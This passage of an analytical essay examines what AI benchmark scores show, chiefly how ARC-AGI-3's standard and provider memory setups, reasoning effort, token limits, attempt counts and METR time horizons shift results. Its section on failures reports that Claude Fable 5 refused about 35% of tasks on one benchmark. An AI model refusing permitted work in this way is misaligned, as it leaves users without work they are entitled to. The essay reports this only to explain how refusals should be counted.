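Zhang also excludes tools and explicit aids to reasoning, and regards training in written reasoning as a workaround that leaves the limits in place. This restriction is fair for testing what the layers can do unaided, but Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs show that the architecture doesn't rule out reliable execution when a model may write out its steps. Zhang's evidence that models explain and execute along separate pathways relies on plots that simplify internal activity and, as Zhang acknowledges, may miss relevant structure. A better test would be to alter the activity involved in explaining the rule and check whether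 the model's comparison of decimals also changes.

Zhang is right that the gap exists. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions models that correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme and then fail to apply it in ways that no person who could define it would. Models that wrote a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi but couldn't list the moves had a milder form of the same problem.

Whether such models are competent depends on what we require. If competence means having a procedure for a whole family of problems, the model has to be able to carry out the procedure on new ones, at least when it has enough room and time. Neither stating a rule nor encoding the right result is enough. A model can repeat a rule from a textbook without being able to use it, and an encoded result concerns only one problem and may have been partly computed by the probe. The model doesn't have to carry out the procedure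 in writing, so Llama's hidden sums count as evidence that it can add, even where it named the wrong month.

A stated rule still matters for predicting what a model will do, because the model's own text becomes part of its input. A tester could have the model write down the rule for comparing decimals, then give it a hundred new pairs with the rule still in its context. If the errors disappear, the model had trouble applying the rule unprompted, and adding the rule to the prompt may be enough to fix the problem. If they continue, a researcher could copy internal activity from correct comparisons into incorrect ones to find the step that goes wrong. Only the developer can do that for closed models such as Claude, so everyone else has to rely on the text the model produces.

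## How budgets and test setups change scores on current benchmarks

A new model release usually changes the weights, the token budget and the software for memory and tools together, so a higher score could come from any of them. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, helps separate these causes because ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, has tested some models in two setups.

The ARC-AGI-3 games come without instructions. A player must try the controls, work out the rules and the goal, and then finish each level in few moves. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of the games. Early models could barely solve them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored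 100% in one setup and 70.3% in the other.

### What the software kept and what it threw away

In the standard setup, every model gets the same bare interface. On each turn, the model reads the current state of the game as text, its earlier moves, and any notes it chose to keep. It reasons privately and then makes a move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the software deleted this private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from its notes. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

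The other setup, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, uses the memory features each developer built for its own models. For OpenAI's models, the software keeps the private reasoning from one turn to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary (called compaction). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two setups for that model, and Faisal gives scores under both setups for two newer models.

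| Model | Standard setup | Provider setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The provider setup mainly relieved a limit on memory. It gave the models no rules, hints or programs, and little extra storage. OpenAI's version held 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters, but most of the text consists of game grids, which take about one token per character. The same space held more useful information. In the multiplication example, the standard setup is like letting the woman keep a small card of notes but taking away her worksheet after every digit.

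The software preserved the model's own work, so the objection that the helper did the reasoning has less force here than in most of the experiments with added help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol provides a rough control. With the same two features, its score rose from 13.3% to only 38.3% on the public games. If retained reasoning and summaries were enough to solve the games, that model should have done much better. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI ran that test itself and ARC Prize considers the public games harder than the unpublished ones it used for GPT-6 Astra.

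Compaction is the feature that most resembles outside help. In the standard setup, a model has to choose what to write down for later, while in the provider setup, software designed by its developer can do some of that work. ARC Prize believes that a truly general system should manage with its own notes. That is reasonable to test, but it means the standard score measures note-taking as well as the ability to work out a game. Some of GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard setup may come from better notes. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote in a dense shorthand of its own, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a three-step plan.

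A hand-built setup can supply much more. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Opus 4.6, using hand-built software, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The software evidently contained something specific to the familiar game. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games, so the provider's general memory features are unlikely to have contained their solutions. However, outsiders can't read the private reasoning that OpenAI's software carries forward, so they can't check exactly how it helped.

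### More thinking in each setup

ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider score | Provider cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
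| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The standard score rose with each increase in effort from low to the highest setting, though the last two increases added only 4.5 and 3.4 points. A forecaster should therefore treat 62.7% as a score at one level of effort, not as the most this model could achieve in the standard setup. It is unclear how much further the score would rise. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

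In the provider setup, the scores are nearly flat at the top of the scale, so extra thinking may have improved the model in ways that these games are too easy to reveal. A curve that levelled off at 60% would instead mean that more of the same resource had stopped helping while the model still failed.

A simple shortage of tokens does not explain GPT-6 Astra's failures in the standard setup. ARC Prize found that on games the model solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster in the provider setup. It achieved less with more tokens in the standard setup, presumably because it kept redoing earlier reasoning. Raising the token budget alone would have left this main problem in place.

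The no-reasoning row is odd because the provider setup raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%, even though the software may have had no private reasoning to preserve. If it had none, most of the gain must have come from how the software handled the rest of the record. In the standard setup, the model also did worse with a little reasoning than with none, which is strange. Without private reasoning, the model may have put more of its thinking into visible notes, which the software kept. OpenAI published only the combined effect of its two settings, so an experiment that switched on each one separately would help separate their effects.

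### How much credit goes to the model

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, scored 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scores came from different setups. In the standard setup, which produced the 7.8%, changing the model raised the score by 54.9 points to 62.7%. Changing the setup added another 37.2 points. People who compare only the 99.9% and the 7.8% could easily credit the whole rise to the better model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the opposite mistake in its title by crediting only the harness (the software around the model).

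That division assumes that ARC Prize kept the standard setup the same between the two tests. It also depends on the order of the changes. The provider setup added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, so if the model had moved to that setup first, the setup might have received a smaller share of the credit. The effects don't simply add up, because better memory helps a model more when it has learned something useful.

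The setup can also change which model looks best. Faisal puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2% in the standard setup, more than ten points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results*, a list with one score per model, has GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Fable's score there is much higher than its standard score, so it presumably comes from the provider setup. The same list has xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05%. It doesn't show the setup for any score, so a reader can't tell from it how much of the gap between Grok and the others comes from memory features.

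According to The Decoder, ARC Prize at first responded to OpenAI's results by defending its standard setup, arguing that leaving out provider-specific settings made comparisons fair. It now reports scores both with and without those settings. This is the better policy because the two scores are useful for different purposes. The score with provider-specific settings is more useful for choosing a coding assistant, since it tests the model with the memory features it will have in use, while the standard score measures how well models cope with an interface that nobody designed for them.

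### Files, programs and long records

OpenAI mentions that a fuller context window can slightly impair a model's performance, and in Zhao's experiments, Qwen3-8B made more mistakes when its lists contained entries it didn't need. Good memory software therefore has to keep facts available without making the model read all of them on every turn.

Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues, who won first place for papers in the 2026 ARC Prize competition, did this by storing a complete history of what the model had seen and done and letting the model search it with code. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) had agents save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that persisted across context windows. That system used an open model that Frieder had compressed to fit on a single graphics card. It ran without internet access and scored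 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

Those files hold the agent's own discoveries, so they reduce how much it has to remember, much as the provider setup does. But Frieder also retrained the model on records of agents at work, and one of the two submissions selected for the competition switched after six hours to weights that had been trained further. Frieder attributes the result to the combination of many choices, so while it is good evidence of what the whole system can do, it is weak evidence about what the original model lacked.

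ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a setup that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes. It then wrote programs to handle fighting, predict where patrols would move, and compare those predictions with what happened. The model had to discover the rules before it could program them, but after that the programs could do the searching, which is part of what the game tests. ARC Prize sensibly treats such results as the performance of the model and its tools together, and notes that the people it tested had neither programs nor a scratch pad.

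### Time horizons

METR condenses an agent's results on many tasks into one number, the time horizon. This is how long a human takes to do tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. The horizon length calculated from accuracy per step counts the agent's steps instead. An agent with a time horizon of one hour might need only five minutes to finish a task that takes a human an hour.

METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and b controls how steeply success falls, the curve is

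success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Ord used figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 50% success on 59-minute tasks and 80% on 15-minute tasks. These give a b of almost exactly 1, so the model's success rate on tasks of t minutes was about 59/(59 + t). That implies roughly 20% success on four-hour tasks.

The horizon describes a model in a particular setup, because anything that changes the success rate changes the horizon. Suppose that better memory software turned a third of the failures on 59-minute tasks into successes. The success rate on those tasks would rise from 50% to 67%, doubling the odds of success from 1:1 to 2:1. If the odds doubled at other lengths too, the horizon would double to 118 minutes with the same model weights. If instead the software crashed on a fifth of all runs, whatever the task, the success rate on a task of t minutes would be 0.8 × 59/(59 + t). That rate is 50% at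 about 35 minutes, which would be the new horizon.

An agent's time horizon also depends on who is timed to set the task lengths. An engineer who knows a program well may fix a fault in it in twenty minutes, while an equally skilled newcomer needs two hours. Timing newcomers would increase the recorded length of every task, and so lengthen the agent's horizon, with no change in the agent's performance.

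### What a success establishes

OpenAI began to suspect the ARC-AGI-3 software partly because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points joined by lines. The conjecture says that if removing any one line never cuts off one part of a network from another, then the network has a collection of closed loops that together use every line exactly twice. A model that can prove this can evidently reason at length, so its score of 7.8% on puzzle games was surprising.

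Faisal mentions two larger results that followed: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, that Levent Alpöge produced working with Claude, and an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow. These successes are better evidence than a high score on familiar exercises, because a model can't copy the solution to an open problem from its training data. A proof is also easier to judge than most long work, because a mathematician or a proof-checking program can verify every step without knowing how anyone found it. So these systems can produce long, correct arguments, and any theory that they only reproduce short patterns from their training is wrong.

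The proofs don't show how reliable the systems are. Suppose a model finds a valid proof on only one attempt in a hundred, and a program can recognize a valid one. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^500, or over 99%. The published proof is flawless whether the model fails often or hardly ever. To judge reliability, we'd need the number of attempts as well as the number of solutions. Similarly, the 372 solved problems that Fortnow counted don't give a success rate unless we know how many others OpenAI's system tried.

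It is also unclear which other problems the successes extend to. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team saw in these results an ability to work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them precisely enough to check. A company planning a merger has no program that can check which plans are good, so a model that produced a good plan once in a hundred attempts would be nearly useless to it. When a mathematician worked with the model, the proof shows what the two can do together, and only a record of who contributed which ideas could show how much the model would have done alone.

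### What readers need to know about a failure

An evaluation report should give the token budget, say how many answers hit it, and describe what the model was doing when it ran out. Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 7.9% on a mathematics test and hit a limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of the problems because it was repeating itself. With its long thinking switched off, the same model scored between 44% and 52% at the same limit, according to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). A larger budget would mostly have produced more repetition, but readers couldn't tell that from the limit and the 93% figure alone.

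GPT-6 Astra later edited 0.016% of that model's weights, which reduced the share of problems that hit the limit to 33.1% and raised the score to 48.1%. Without the figures for cut-off answers, the edit would look like a large improvement in mathematical ability. Similar edits to a small Google model that rarely loops raised its score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

Evaluators should count refusals separately. On a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and the service switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through them, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. The switch appeared in a separate log, not in the answer, so a careless tester could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The evaluators compared Fable 5 with other models both on tasks it answered alone and on tasks where Opus 4.8 contributed some or all of the answer.

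The right way to count refusals depends on what the reader wants to know. If a model refuses 35% of tasks and solves half of the rest, it scores 32.5% with refusals counted as failures and 50% with them left out. A customer who will encounter the same refusals needs the lower figure. The higher figure is closer to measuring ability, but it could mislead if the refused tasks were harder or easier than the others.

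Readers also need to know which settings a tester left out, and why. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window allowed only one effort level, "high", on ARC-AGI-3, where the model scored 30.16%. GPT-6 Astra scored almost eight points higher at "maximum" than at "high" in the standard setup. Opus 5 might have gained more or less than that, and its score does not show how it would perform at its greatest effort.

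ARC Prize sets a good example in other respects by turning tools off by default, declaring any it allows, and publishing replays of the games so readers can see whether a model misunderstood the rules or forgot them. Its policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every GPT-6 Astra run cost more than $17,000. If other models had to stop at the cap, their failures might reflect a smaller budget, so each score should appear with the limit that actually applied.

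The number of attempts matters for the same reason. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has a 66% chance of solving it at least once in three tries. Testers who count the best of three should report that, along with whether they repeated runs that failed because of a network fault. Otherwise readers can't distinguish a reliable model from one that had several chances.

Human scores also need careful interpretation. People can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but OpenAI estimated from the records of play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The standard for an efficient solution is the median number of moves among the people who finished a level, which leaves out everyone who gave up. GPT-6 Astra in the provider setup used fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels.

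The roughly 500 people ARC Prize tested also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, as models do in the provider setup but not in the standard one. Researchers could test people under conditions closer to the standard setup by bringing in a new player for every move and showing each one only the recent moves and the notes earlier players left.
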